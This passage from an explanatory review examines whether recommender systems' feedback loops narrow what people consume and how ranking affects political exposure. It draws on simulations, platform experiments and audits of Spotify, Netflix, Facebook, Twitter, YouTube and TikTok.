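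It is less clear that the loop caused the convergence. The single-training runs also gave users 50 rounds without recommendations at the start, compared with ten in the retraining runs, so the two set-ups differed in more than how often the model was retrained. Krauth and colleagues later ran a better comparison in a rebuilt version of the same environment. Their control made ordinary recommendations but learned from reactions to randomly chosen items, so its own choices never fed back into its training. If the loop had caused the convergence, the control should have produced less overlap, but it produced more.

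In that environment, the loop seems to have reduced convergence rather than caused it. Krauth and colleagues attribute the overlap to the type of model and the amount of data. Matrix factorisation compresses all users' preferences into a few dimensions, whether or not its data come from a loop. In a second environment, based on real film ratings, the loop did make users' recommendations more alike. So the loop can cause convergence, but finding convergence is not enough to show that the loop caused it.

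### Shopping and listening over two simulated years

Recent simulations start from records of real behaviour. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used Amazon purchase histories and reported that the loop made individual shoppers' purchases more varied while concentrating total demand on a few items. Four months later, most of the same team reinterpreted the increase in individual variety in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), which added listening records from the music site Last.fm and followed the simulated users over time.

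The researchers simulated 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 Last.fm listeners for 24 months, using eight recommenders that were retrained during the simulation. They varied the adoption rate, which is the chance that a user picks from the recommended list rather than choosing independently, testing values of 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%.

When the researchers held fixed how much users relied on recommendations and followed the same users from month to month, individual variety fell throughout the two years, in both the Last.fm and Amazon datasets and with every recommender. Users who relied more on recommendations started with more variety and then narrowed in much the same way as the others. At the end of the two years, these users still had more varied listening on Last.fm, while on Amazon the effect was weak and depended on the recommender. Comparing users only at that point makes recommendations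 appear to increase variety.

Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop progressively narrows what individuals consume. This conclusion goes further than their results support, because they report narrowing at every adoption rate they tested, including zero, where users never pick a recommended item. In the simulation, these users choose from a set in which 40% of the items are popular with everyone, 40% are the user's own past favourites and only 20% are new to the user. That rule could narrow consumption without any recommender.

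Findings about variety also depend on how it is measured. The measure here is a Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, applied to how often a person consumed each item they consumed at all. It captures how evenly they spread their attention, not how many different things they tried. Someone who plays two artists equally often therefore counts as perfectly varied, while someone who plays fifty artists, one of them every day, counts as less varied. With one recommender on Last.fm, the apparent gain in variety came from people dividing their plays more evenly among artists they already listened to, with hardly any new ones.

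The results on shared demand are easier to attribute to recommendations, because they differ clearly between adoption rates. The Gini coefficient for purchases across all items would be 0 if all items sold equally and 1 if a single item took all sales. With the recommender that concentrated Amazon demand most, it rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. With the same recommender, for example, coffee sold 36% more at 80% adoption than at 20%, and electrical outlets sold 86% less. With three of the eight recommenders, the overlap between shoppers more than doubled from no adoption to full adoption.

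On Last.fm, overlap between listeners rose by at most 15%. Its catalogue is much larger relative to the number of users, so people have more room to differ. One simple recommender, which suggests items that often appear alongside those a user already has, even brought new listeners to little-known artists. The choice of recommender and the relative size of the catalogue mattered as much as the feedback loop itself.

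### Recommenders that generate their suggestions

Some newer systems, called generative recommenders, generate the next item instead of scoring a list of candidates. They give every item a short sequence of codes that runs from general to specific, then produce the next item's codes one at a time, as a language model produces words. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared two of these systems with two conventional models that also predict the next item from a user's history.

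A language model simulated the users. For each user, it received a profile based on a real customer's Amazon purchases and had to pick one of five recommended products. The researchers then retrained the recommender on all the choices and repeated the process, for 15 rounds in total. They simulated about 4,900 buyers of office products and 19,400 buyers of toys and games.

| Recommender | Type | Overlap between users at the end, office products | Overlap between users at the end, toys | Concentration of exposure, toys: first round to last |
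|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Conventional | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 to 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | Conventional | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 to 0.760 |
| TIGER | Generative | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 to 0.970 |
| OneRec | Generative | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 to 0.916 |

The range of product categories in users' recommendations shrank in most runs, generally more slowly with the generative models. Yang and colleagues conclude that these models are less prone to narrowing and convergence. The figures for office products support this, but those for toys are mixed. Of the four models, OneRec ended with the most overlap between users' recommendations, and Mamba4Rec, a conventional model, spread exposure most evenly. Exposure became more concentrated with every model on both datasets.

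In the generative models, the first code picks a broad region of the catalogue, and later codes pick items within it. With TIGER on office products, the ten most common first codes accounted for 27% of recommendations at the start and 87% at the end, while the last code stayed fairly varied. A user might see many different pens and hardly anything else. Larger versions of OneRec kept more of their codes in use, though mainly on the toys dataset. The researchers ran each configuration only once.

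### What the simulated users are able to do

Each of these results follows partly from rules that the researchers wrote for their users.

| Study | Do tastes change? | Can the user refuse? | Do new items arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Yes, after every showing | Yes, by not clicking | In some runs |
| Chaney and colleagues | No | No, but can take a low-ranked item | Ten per round |
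| Barlacchi and colleagues | Independent choices follow popularity and habit | At a fixed rate | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes, the language model updates the user's profile every five rounds | No, must pick one of five | No |

Forcing simulated users to choose matters a great deal, because a toy buyer who sees five board games has to take one, and the next model then learns that the user likes board games. A real customer might close the page, search for a kite or buy nothing for six months. None of the four simulations lets users rely less on a dull feed or leave the site, even though that would give a company a reason to change the feed. The simulations also leave out the people who make the items, who may copy whatever is doing well and so narrow the range of items available.

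Researchers can use simulations to separate causes, as Krauth and colleagues did with their control, but not to measure how strong a mechanism is in real life. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their own figures, which they did not calibrate against real customer behavior. Measuring the strength requires experiments on real listeners and shoppers.

### Exploration and what it costs

The site in the first example could correct its mistake by showing an astronomy video now and then. This is called exploration, and its simplest form is to fill a small share of slots at random. Doing so immediately reduces clicks. Suppose users click 10% of the items a site ranks at the top and 1% of items chosen at random. If the site fills 50 of every 1,000 slots at random, it gets 95.5 clicks instead of 100. The random slots provide data on items the site would otherwise never have shown. They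 also provide reactions to items whose chances of being shown are known, which engineers need for the weighting corrections described earlier.

More refined methods explore where the record is thin. One of them, the upper confidence bound method, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each item's past click rate. Jiang and colleagues tested a version with this formula:

score = past click rate + √(2 × ln(1 + t × (ln t)²) / times shown)

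Here t is the number of rounds so far and ln is the natural logarithm. In the example with two topics, after 100 further videos the site has shown cooking 110 times and astronomy ten times, so t is 120. Cooking scores 0.51 + 0.38 = 0.89 and astronomy scores 0.50 + 1.26 = 1.76, so the site would show astronomy next. A topic's bonus shrinks each time the site shows it, so a topic that the user actually dislikes soon drops in the ranking.

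Another method, Thompson sampling, draws a click rate for each item at random from the range that fits the item's record, then shows the item with the highest draw. The range narrows as an item is shown more often, so it is much wider after 10 showings than after 110. With the record above, the system would show astronomy almost half the time, even though the site has rarely shown it before.

In the simulations by Jiang and colleagues, the upper confidence bound method and Thompson sampling both slowed the drift compared with the greedy model that had perfect information. The upper confidence bound method slowed it more because it tries every unseen item first. With a fixed pool of 100 items, both still ended up showing mostly the same five. To stop the drift, they needed a supply of new items. When the pool grew from 100 items to 600 over 10,000 rounds, the upper confidence bound method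 almost halted the drift. Thompson sampling did so only when the pool grew to about 50,000. News sites get new items at a high rate, unlike a shop that sells the same 2,000 products every year.

Weighting the data can also weaken the loop. Krauth and colleagues reject fully random recommendations, which would break the loop completely but make the service useless. They instead adapt inverse-propensity weighting to work even when a site never recommends the same item twice. In one simulated test, their version cut the average squared error of predicted ratings from 2.00 to 1.82. Like the weighting described earlier, it can't help with items that a user had no chance of seeing, so it can't replace exploration.

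Whether people are better off after months of exploration depends on how they react to unfamiliar items, which a formula for simulated clicks cannot determine. An experiment on the social network Bluesky is testing the feedback loop itself with real people. According to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register randomised trials, the experiment uses a feed called Graze Trending News, and its investigators work at institutions including Cornell University and Graze Social.

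The researchers planned to divide about 9,000 users at random into nine groups, three for each of three ranking rules. Each group is a separate "world" in which the ranking responds to that group's own likes, replies and reposts. The three worlds under one rule differ only by chance at the start. If different posts rank highest in each, early luck probably decided the outcome, as the extra click did for cooking.

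One of the three rules counts interactions, much like the feed's existing ranking. The other two divide interactions by the number of times the feed has shown a post, so that a post doesn't rank highly just because many people have seen it. Rates based on a few showings are unreliable, so the researchers smooth them, lightly under one rule and heavily under the other. For a related measure of post quality, they add ten imaginary showings at the average rate. If the average is 2%, a post with one like from one showing scores 11% instead of 100%.

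In May 2026, the researchers expected that ranking by rate would make a post's success less dependent on luck. By June, their main hypothesis was instead that rules that spread attention more evenly may do so by making success more arbitrary, because a ranking that reacts quickly to a few local likes also reacts to noise. They scheduled the intervention for 23 June to 23 September 2026, within a trial that runs until March 2027. Posts leave the feed after 48 hours, so the experiment can show how the loop distributes attention among news posts, but not whether one person's interests narrow over several years.

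## Whether recommendations narrow what people hear, watch and buy

The feedback-loop simulations mostly show variety falling over time, but experiments on live services give mixed results. Personalised recommendations narrowed what each podcast listener chose but made listeners differ more from one another, while recommendations in an online shop concentrated sales on popular products without clearly narrowing what each customer bought. The effect depends a lot on what people would have seen without the recommendations.

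### Measuring variety

The simplest measure is the number of categories a person consumes. Entropy also takes account of how evenly they spread their attention:

entropy = −Σ share of category × ln(share of category)

It is 0 when everything falls into one category and highest when every category has an equal share. The two measures can lead to different conclusions about the same person. Suppose someone plays 20 podcast episodes in March and 20 in April.

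| Month | Comedy | True crime | News | Sport | Number of categories | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.69 |
| April | 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.59 |

The number of categories doubled, but entropy fell because the listener now spends most of their time on comedy.

Neither measure depends on how alike the items are. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) compare someone who plays two Beatles songs equally often with someone who divides their time equally between a funk song and a Gregorian chant. If each song counts as its own category, both listeners have an entropy of 0.69. The researchers instead represented each song by an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for songs that often appear in the same playlists. They then measured how similar a person's songs are, on average,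 to the middle of that person's collection. A high score means little variety. Two nearly identical songs score close to 1, and two unrelated ones score about 0.71. The measures often give similar results, and on Spotify this score had a correlation of −0.77 with entropy across genres.

Researchers measure how concentrated demand is across a whole service with the Gini coefficient and the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. The latter is the sum of the squares of all items' shares. Two titles with half the audience each give an index of 0.5, and ten equally popular titles give 0.1.

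### Podcasts on Spotify

In April 2019, Spotify wanted more of its music listeners to try podcasts. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analysed a two-week experiment on 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on Spotify. Everyone saw a row of ten suggestions called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home page. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts from each user's music history and demographic details. The other group saw the ten podcasts most popular among users of their own gender, age group and country.

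The personalised list raised the share of users who played any podcast from 4.8% to 6.5%, and plays per user by 28.9%. Among those who played something, the entropy of podcast categories, a measure of variety, was 11.5% lower than in the other group. But listeners differed more from one another, as the measured difference between each listener's mix of categories and the group's average mix was 6.0% higher. Listening was also less concentrated on the biggest shows, with the Gini coefficient for the top 1,000 podcasts falling from 0.692 to 0.642.

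The 11.5% figure compares two somewhat different groups, because the personalised list led more users to try a podcast. Counting everyone in the experiment doesn't solve this, because people who play nothing have an entropy of 0 and the personalised list left fewer of them, which is the only reason average entropy then rises by 21%. In a fuller version of the paper, Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast with either list, and found that their entropy fell by 11.3%. The estimate assumes that users with the same age, gender and length of membership are otherwise comparable.

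It is less clear what this fall meant for the listeners, who averaged only about one and a half podcast plays each. Many podcasts have several category tags, and the researchers divided each play equally among them, so someone who played only *World's Best Parents*, which has four tags, has an entropy of 1.39, while someone who played only *Trial By Stone*, which has one, has an entropy of 0. Holtz and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the fall came from podcasts with fewer tags. They argue that such podcasts probably cover a narrower range of subjects, which is reasonable, but playing them doesn't mean a person has given up interests.

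Personalisation may also have affected what people looked for on their own. Entropy was 17.7% lower for podcasts played from the home page and 3.3% lower for those played elsewhere in the app. These figures again compare different sets of listeners. Holtz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a news website in which personalisation narrowed what individuals consumed, even in parts of the site that were not personalised.

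The differences between the groups shrank quickly once the experiment ended. The researchers took this as a sign that a company can correct unwanted effects of personalisation. But Spotify had removed the row of suggestions, and in late May it gave the personalised version to everyone, so in the later weeks both groups had the same recommendations. The lists also stayed fixed during the experiment, so it left out the feedback loop.

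### Recommendations in an online shop

*Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) argued that recommenders could lead each shopper to new products while leading everyone to the same ones. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) tested this using data from an experiment on the Canadian website of one of North America's five largest retailers. The data covered 1.14 million visitors and 82,290 products over two weeks in August 2013.

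Most visitors saw no recommendations. About one in ten saw a panel of products that people who viewed the current item had also viewed, and another tenth saw a panel based on what people had bought together. Both panels were also based on the visitor's own history, and the retailer retrained the models every three days.

Sales became more concentrated with either recommendation panel, and more so with the one based on purchases. With that panel, the bestselling product subcategory had 5.6% of sales, compared with 2.2% without recommendations, and the top five had 14.5%, compared with 10.0%. Sales of less popular products also rose, but by less than those of popular products, so the less popular products lost market share.

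Lee and Hosanagar found no clear change in the variety of what each person bought. Films were an exception, where individual variety and the concentration of sales rose together. With the purchase-based panel, customers bought films from more genres than before, but the leading genre's share of film sales was 11 percentage points larger. Comedy fans and action fans both tried other genres, and many of them bought the same comedies.

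The evidence on individuals is weak, though, and the study could easily have missed a real narrowing. Only about 1.5% of visitors bought anything, and most of those bought a single item, which is little evidence of how varied a person's purchases are. The researchers also calculated each person's Gini coefficient over every subcategory on the site, including those where the person had no activity. The averages for all three groups were therefore about 0.998, with tiny differences between them.

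The effect on total demand was the opposite of the one on Spotify. Holtz and colleagues suggest that differences in the algorithms, the products and the ways of measuring variety may explain this. Measurement can't be the whole explanation, because the same measure, the Gini coefficient, rose in the shop and fell on Spotify. A simpler possible explanation is that the control groups differed. On Spotify, personalised suggestions replaced a list of hits that was the same for everyone in a demographic group, so they were almost bound to spread listening out. In the shop, the control group saw no recommendations, and suggestions based on other people's purchases tend to favour products that already sell well.

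### Songs people choose and songs chosen for them

Anderson and colleagues analysed a much larger set of Spotify listening data, but did not run an experiment. Their data covered about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million users in the first 28 days of July 2019. For paying users, they compared what people chose themselves, through searches or their own playlists, with what Spotify chose for them, through personalised playlists or radio stations. Nearly everyone's own choices were more varied than Spotify's choices for them. Over a year, people whose listening became more varied also shifted towards their own collections and away from Spotify's selections.

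This could happen because recommendations narrow people's taste, or because people use recommendations and search for different purposes. Someone might put on a jazz station while cooking dinner and search for everything else. Anderson and colleagues say they can't tell these explanations apart. They also count playlists compiled by human editors as directed by Spotify, so the gap doesn't reflect algorithms alone.

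People with narrow tastes may also use recommendations more because the recommendations work better for them. The same paper reports a one-week randomised test on 540,000 users of Spotify's free version. Ordering playlists by similarity to a user's taste, instead of by popularity, raised the number of songs played by 26% among listeners with narrow tastes and by 10% among those with broad tastes. If listeners with narrow tastes then relied more on recommendations, heavy use would be correlated with narrow listening even if recommendations had changed nobody's taste.

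Spotify users who listened to varied music were also up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave within a year than equally active users with narrow tastes. If variety keeps people subscribed, a company has a commercial reason to avoid narrowing what they hear. But variety may not be the cause, since keen music lovers may both explore more and stay longer.

### Hits and lesser-known titles on Netflix

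Recommenders have changed a great deal since those studies. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) tested newer improvements on 8.56 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start. The other received every later update, such as new model designs and different weights for plays and thumbs-up ratings. None of the updates was meant to promote less popular titles.

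The updates nevertheless moved recommendations away from the most popular 5% of titles. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a measure of concentration, fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. Moderately popular titles gained most, and the least popular half of the catalogue hardly benefited. Aridor and colleagues, who all worked for Netflix, attribute this to how much data each title has. The old system already matched hits to viewers well, and niche titles still have too few viewers for a model to learn who would like them. Moderately popular titles have enough viewers for a better model to identify other people who would like them.

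Subscribers watched 0.37% more hours and 1.2% more different titles. Individuals therefore watched a slightly wider range of titles, but not necessarily more kinds, since a person might watch three crime series instead of two. Some of the extra titles may also have been poor choices. The number of titles that people watched for at least 30 minutes (or to the end, if shorter) rose by 1.3%, but these titles made up a slightly smaller share of everything they started.

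### Short videos and finer categories

Whether recommendations seem to narrow what people watch on video apps can depend on how finely researchers divide the content. *Simulating Filter Bubble on Short-video Recommender System with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) uses data from a large Chinese platform, with 21 top-level categories, 55 at the second level and 232 at the third. A video might belong to sports, then soccer, then Manchester United. If someone's feed stays one-third sports but the sports videos are increasingly about one club, the top-level figures will not change.

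*Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) says that a 2024 study by Sukiennik, Gao and Li found a stronger filter bubble when categories were more detailed. The study measured the share of all categories that appear in a person's recommendations. But fifty videos could cover all 21 top-level categories and at most 22% of the 232 bottom-level ones, even if a platform chose the videos at random. Low coverage of bottom-level categories is therefore evidence of narrowing only if it falls over time or is lower than in a suitable comparison feed.

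*A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) tracked coverage for seven days, using the median user as the benchmark. The extent of filter bubbles stayed roughly stable among people who watched at least three videos a day and rose steadily among those who watched fewer. Heavy users therefore do not always become the most confined. But someone who watches two videos a day sees only 14 in a week, so part of the difference may reflect how little they watched.

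*PersonaAct* (2026), an audit with AI agents that imitate real users, found that videos recommended on the Chinese site Bilibili became less varied. The agents started with new accounts, and the number of categories in each run of 50 videos fell as they watched. Some decline is expected, because a site has no data on a new user's tastes and has to try many kinds of video at first. A fall in variety alone doesn't show whether the recommendations now match the person's tastes better or the site has stopped offering anything else.

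Feng and colleagues try to separate the two by simulating the same users twice, once deliberately exploring and once relying on the recommendations. They divide the number of categories shown to the explorers by the number shown to the others. If the explorers see 12 categories and the others 8, the result is 1.5. A result near 1 means that exploring hardly helps, which is closer to the filter bubble people fear. In one of their simulations, making users more adventurous slowed the decline in variety more than switching to a different recommender did.

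### The comparison feed and the time horizon

The live experiments give different answers partly because they compare different things.

| Study | What changed | Each person's range | Demand across items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz and colleagues | Personal suggestions replaced popular ones | Narrower | More spread out |
| Lee and Hosanagar | Recommendations replaced none | No clear change, wider for films | More concentrated |
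| Aridor and colleagues | A newer recommender replaced an older one | 1.2% more titles | More spread out |

Personalisation is likely to narrow a person's range when it replaces a varied general list, unless engineers reorder the results to keep the person's smaller interests in proportion. For example, a list of hits for a whole age group probably mixes comedy, news and crime, while a list for a crime fan contains more crime. Personalisation can widen the range when the person would otherwise have returned to familiar things, or when a better model finds suitable titles beyond the hits.

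Whether a recommender increases or reduces variety also depends on what it is compared with. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a statistical model of Netflix viewing to estimate the effect of replacing the current system. Recommending the most popular titles would cut engagement by 12%, and going back to matrix factorisation would cut it by 4%. Both would greatly reduce the variety of what people watch. Random recommendations would cut engagement by 16% and barely increase variety.

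The length of a test matters because a model keeps learning from people's reactions. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a campaign on a large short-video platform in which celebrities told late-night users to go to bed. For a week, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign.

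Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender, which had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos and rarely shown them any. The campaign acted as unplanned exploration, and the system kept recommending related videos afterwards. A brief change can therefore alter a feed for weeks when the model learns from it. This could widen the feed of someone who had seen few such videos, or narrow it if the videos crowded out other subjects.

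The podcast and shop experiments lasted two weeks, and the Netflix experiment lasted 60 days. These periods are too short to detect the gradual narrowing that simulations produce over two years. To test for that narrowing, a platform would have to keep a random group of users on a different recommender for two years and measure the variety of what they consume in both broad and fine categories.

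## How one-sided political exposure is and how much of it ranking causes

A feed can score well on variety and still be politically one-sided. Someone who divides their reading evenly among twenty left-leaning outlets has high entropy across outlets but rarely sees a conservative argument. Ranking may not be the cause, so researchers measure the political mix separately for the accounts a person follows, the ranked feed, and the stories they open.

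### Friends, ranking and clicks on Facebook

Facebook researchers Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) made an early measurement of this kind with the company's own data. *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* covers 10.1 million American users who stated a political leaning on their profiles, over six months from July 2014. The researchers kept about 226,000 stories on subjects such as politics and world affairs, and scored each by the average leaning of the people who shared it. A story counts as cross-cutting for a liberal if mostly conservatives shared it, and vice versa.

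| Cross-cutting share of stories | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| If they came from random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by the user's friends | 24% | 35% |
| Shown in the feed after ranking | about 23% | about 34% |
| Opened by the user | about 21% | about 30% |

The last two rows follow from relative reductions that Bakshy and colleagues report. Ranking made a cross-cutting story less likely to appear than an agreeable one, by 8% for liberals and 5% for conservatives. Once a story was in the feed, liberals were 6% less likely to click on it if it was cross-cutting, and conservatives 17%. Of every 100 stories that a liberal's friends shared, for example, 24 were cross-cutting. Reducing those by 8% leaves about 22 out of 98, or 23%. (This simplifies slightly by treating every other story as agreeable.)

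Friends made the largest difference to how one-sided people's political exposure was, especially for liberals. But few people were cut off from the other side. For the median liberal, a fifth of the friends who stated a political leaning were conservative.

Bakshy and colleagues concluded that people's own choices limited their exposure to opposing views more than the algorithm did. In a company blog post, *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook*, they said their research conflicted with the idea of echo chambers and filter bubbles.

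Critics immediately objected to the comparison between choice and algorithm. Clicking had a larger effect than ranking for conservatives, but for liberals ranking had a slightly larger effect (8%) than clicking (6%). The two effects are also hard to separate. Facebook's ranking took account of which websites a user had clicked on before, so part of its effect repeated the user's earlier choices, which had depended on earlier feeds. The researchers also corrected the click figures for position bias. This is sensible for measuring taste, but if a cross-cutting story lost clicks because ranking placed it lower, that loss is counted as an effect of neither the algorithm nor the user's choice.

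Facebook had also suggested some of those friends. Messing (2023) acknowledged in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that the conclusion had ignored friend recommendations and the ways a site's design steers behaviour. Much larger figures for the same study, 15% for ranking and 70% for clicks, also circulate, but they come from the journal's short summary and don't match the article.

### Websites and individual stories in 2020

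González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, repeated the comparison with data on 208 million American users during the 2020 election. They measured how separate the two sides' news diets were with a segregation index. For each news source, they took the conservative share of its audience, then calculated:

index = average conservative share across what conservatives see − average conservative share across what liberals see

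The segregation index is 0 if both sides see the same sources equally often and 1 if they have no sources in common. Segregation on Facebook was high, and it rose from the news users could have seen in their feeds to the news they did see, and again to the news they engaged with. A substantial part of the news had an almost exclusively conservative audience.

The rise after ranking depends on what counts as a source. Suppose a video site hosts two political videos:

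| | Views by conservatives | Views by liberals |
|---|---|---|
| Video A | 90 | 10 |
| Video B | 10 | 90 |
| Whole site | 100 | 100 |

If the whole site counts as one source, the index is 0. If each video counts separately, the average conservative share is 0.82 for the videos conservatives see (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and 0.18 for the videos liberals see, so the index is 0.64.

González-Bailón and colleagues found that segregation rose after ranking when they measured it by website, but on average stayed the same when they measured it by individual story, where it was much higher both before and after ranking. Messing argues for measuring by story, and the researchers warn that measuring by website can greatly understate segregation. Messing suggests that ranking may have favoured links to partisan sites over links to mixed ones such as YouTube, which would raise the website index even if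 the stories people saw were no more partisan. Messing has a stake in the argument as a co-author of the 2015 paper and a former Facebook employee, but the discrepancy between the two measures appears in the new study's own results.

The average also combines opposite effects, since ranking slightly increased segregation in stories from users and pages but reduced it in stories from Facebook groups. David Lazer, one of the lead researchers, said in Northeastern Global News' *Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says* that pages and groups, rather than contact between individual users, drove much of the segregation. People choose which pages to follow and which groups to join, but Facebook also recommends them, and comparing news before and after ranking doesn't measure the effect of those recommendations.

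So Facebook's ranking seems to have done little, on average, to make already one-sided feeds more one-sided. A companion study, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, found that about half of what the typical American user saw in 2020 came from like-minded sources.

### A tilt towards one side on Twitter

Ranking can also favour one party across all users, whatever their own views. Twitter had unusually good data on this because it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological feed when it introduced its ranked feed in 2016. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked feed.

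"Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter" measured amplification as the percentage increase in the share of users a set of tweets reached in the ranked feed compared with the chronological feed. If 2% of users with the chronological feed and 3% of users with the ranked feed see at least one tweet from a party, the amplification is 50%. The study covered 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries, from April to mid-August 2020.

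Ranking amplified all the major parties. In six of the seven countries, it amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party more than its left-wing counterpart. The gap was widest in Canada (167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals) and the United Kingdom (176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour). In Germany, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones, contrary to a common belief about such algorithms.

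The researchers found no link between party and amplification when they looked at politicians individually. The two results are compatible because a party's reach counts each user only once. Suppose two politicians each reach 10 people in the chronological feed, with no overlap, and ranking doubles each audience to 20. If ranking shows both politicians to the same 20 people, their party still reaches 20 users, and its amplification is zero. If the audiences remain separate, the party reaches 40 users, and its amplification is 100%.

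A tilt of this kind is different from a filter bubble, as an invented example with ten political posts per feed shows:

| Feed | Left-leaning user | Right-leaning user | Right-wing posts in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 8 left, 2 right | 2 left, 8 right | 10 of 20 |
| Ranked, with bubbles | 9 left, 1 right | 1 left, 9 right | 10 of 20 |
| Ranked, with a tilt to the right | 6 left, 4 right | 1 left, 9 right | 13 of 20 |

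Bubbles make both users' feeds more one-sided without favouring either party overall, whereas the tilt favours the right and gives the left-leaning user a more mixed feed. Huszár and colleagues counted how many people saw a party's tweets without separating them by their politics, so their results can't show whether the extra tweets from Canadian Conservatives mostly reached supporters or opponents. In the comparison by Milli and colleagues described earlier, ranking showed people more from their political opponents than the chronological feed did.

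The experiment probably underestimates ranking's effect, because users with the chronological feed still saw posts that others had found in ranked feeds and shared, which made the two groups more alike. The experiment also doesn't show why the right gained more. Huszár and colleagues suggest that the parties' different strategies on Twitter may explain it.

The accounts that gain or lose exposure from ranking also differ in more than party. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking in early 2023 reduced the presence of news outlets most, probably because they post very often and fill a chronological feed. The ranking boosted Elon Musk's account far more than any other. In an experiment on X later that year, the ranked feed raised the share of right-leaning posts by 2.9 percentage points, according to Timothy Graham of Queensland University of Technology. The computer scientist Walter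 Quattrociocchi cautions in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that ranking for engagement could favour a different side in another country or on another platform.

### Three ways to test YouTube

Some studies of YouTube found that chains of recommendations led to more extreme videos, and others found that they led back to the mainstream, as Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) note in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from differences in what the researchers compared.

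In *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation System for Ideologically Congenial, Extreme, and Problematic Recommendations* (2023), Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 automated accounts. Each account watched videos of one political leaning, then followed YouTube's recommendations from video to video. YouTube recommended videos to partisan accounts that matched their leaning, and did so increasingly for right-leaning accounts as they followed more recommendations. The recommendations did not become meaningfully more extreme, but more of them came from channels the researchers classed as problematic, such as conspiracy channels. Videos from such channels made up at most 2.5% of recommendations, though more than a third of the accounts encountered them.

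For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,181 Americans and recorded their browsing in 2020. A small group accounted for most of the viewing of extremist channels and of "alternative" ones, which are less extreme but often lead toward extremist content. These viewers already had high levels of racial and gender resentment, and often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. YouTube rarely recommended such videos to people who did not subscribe. However, it had changed its recommender in 2019, and some subscribers may have discovered the channels through earlier recommendations.

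In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) had one bot, an automated account, replay everything a real user had watched. Other bots replayed the first part of the same history, then chose only from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. The difference between the two measures how far the user's own choices departed from what the recommender would have supplied. On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content than the real users, and the gap was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside the video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, while those on the home page changed more slowly.

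The first and third methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same recommender. Suppose 80% of what someone watches is partisan, YouTube's recommendations for them are 50% partisan, and a new account gets recommendations that are 10% partisan. The user's recommendations are more partisan than the new account's, so YouTube has personalised them towards partisan videos, but they are less partisan than the user's own viewing, so YouTube is a moderating influence by that comparison. Browsing data show how many people end up watching such videos at all.

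None of these methods fully captures how people and recommendations interact. A bot that follows a fixed rule may not choose as a real person would, since a person might pick the most partisan suggestion every time. Browsing data include such choices, but they don't show what that person would have watched on a site without recommendations.

### TikTok before the 2024 election

TikTok's "For You" feed gives users less choice, because the app picks each next video. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) audited it from 30 April to 11 November 2024 in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. Each week they set up 21 phones with new accounts that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. All but three of the accounts first spent a day watching up to 400 videos from channels that supported one party. For the next six days, every account watched whatever TikTok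 recommended. Of 567 runs, 323 produced enough usable data, totalling more than 280,000 recommendations.

Accounts that started with Republican videos received about 11.5% more content favourable to their own side than accounts that started with Democratic ones. The Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more content from the opposing side than the Republican accounts did. Both groups received more videos for their own side than accounts that did not start with political videos. The feed thus followed the user's apparent politics and also tilted towards Republicans, much like the last row of the invented example above.

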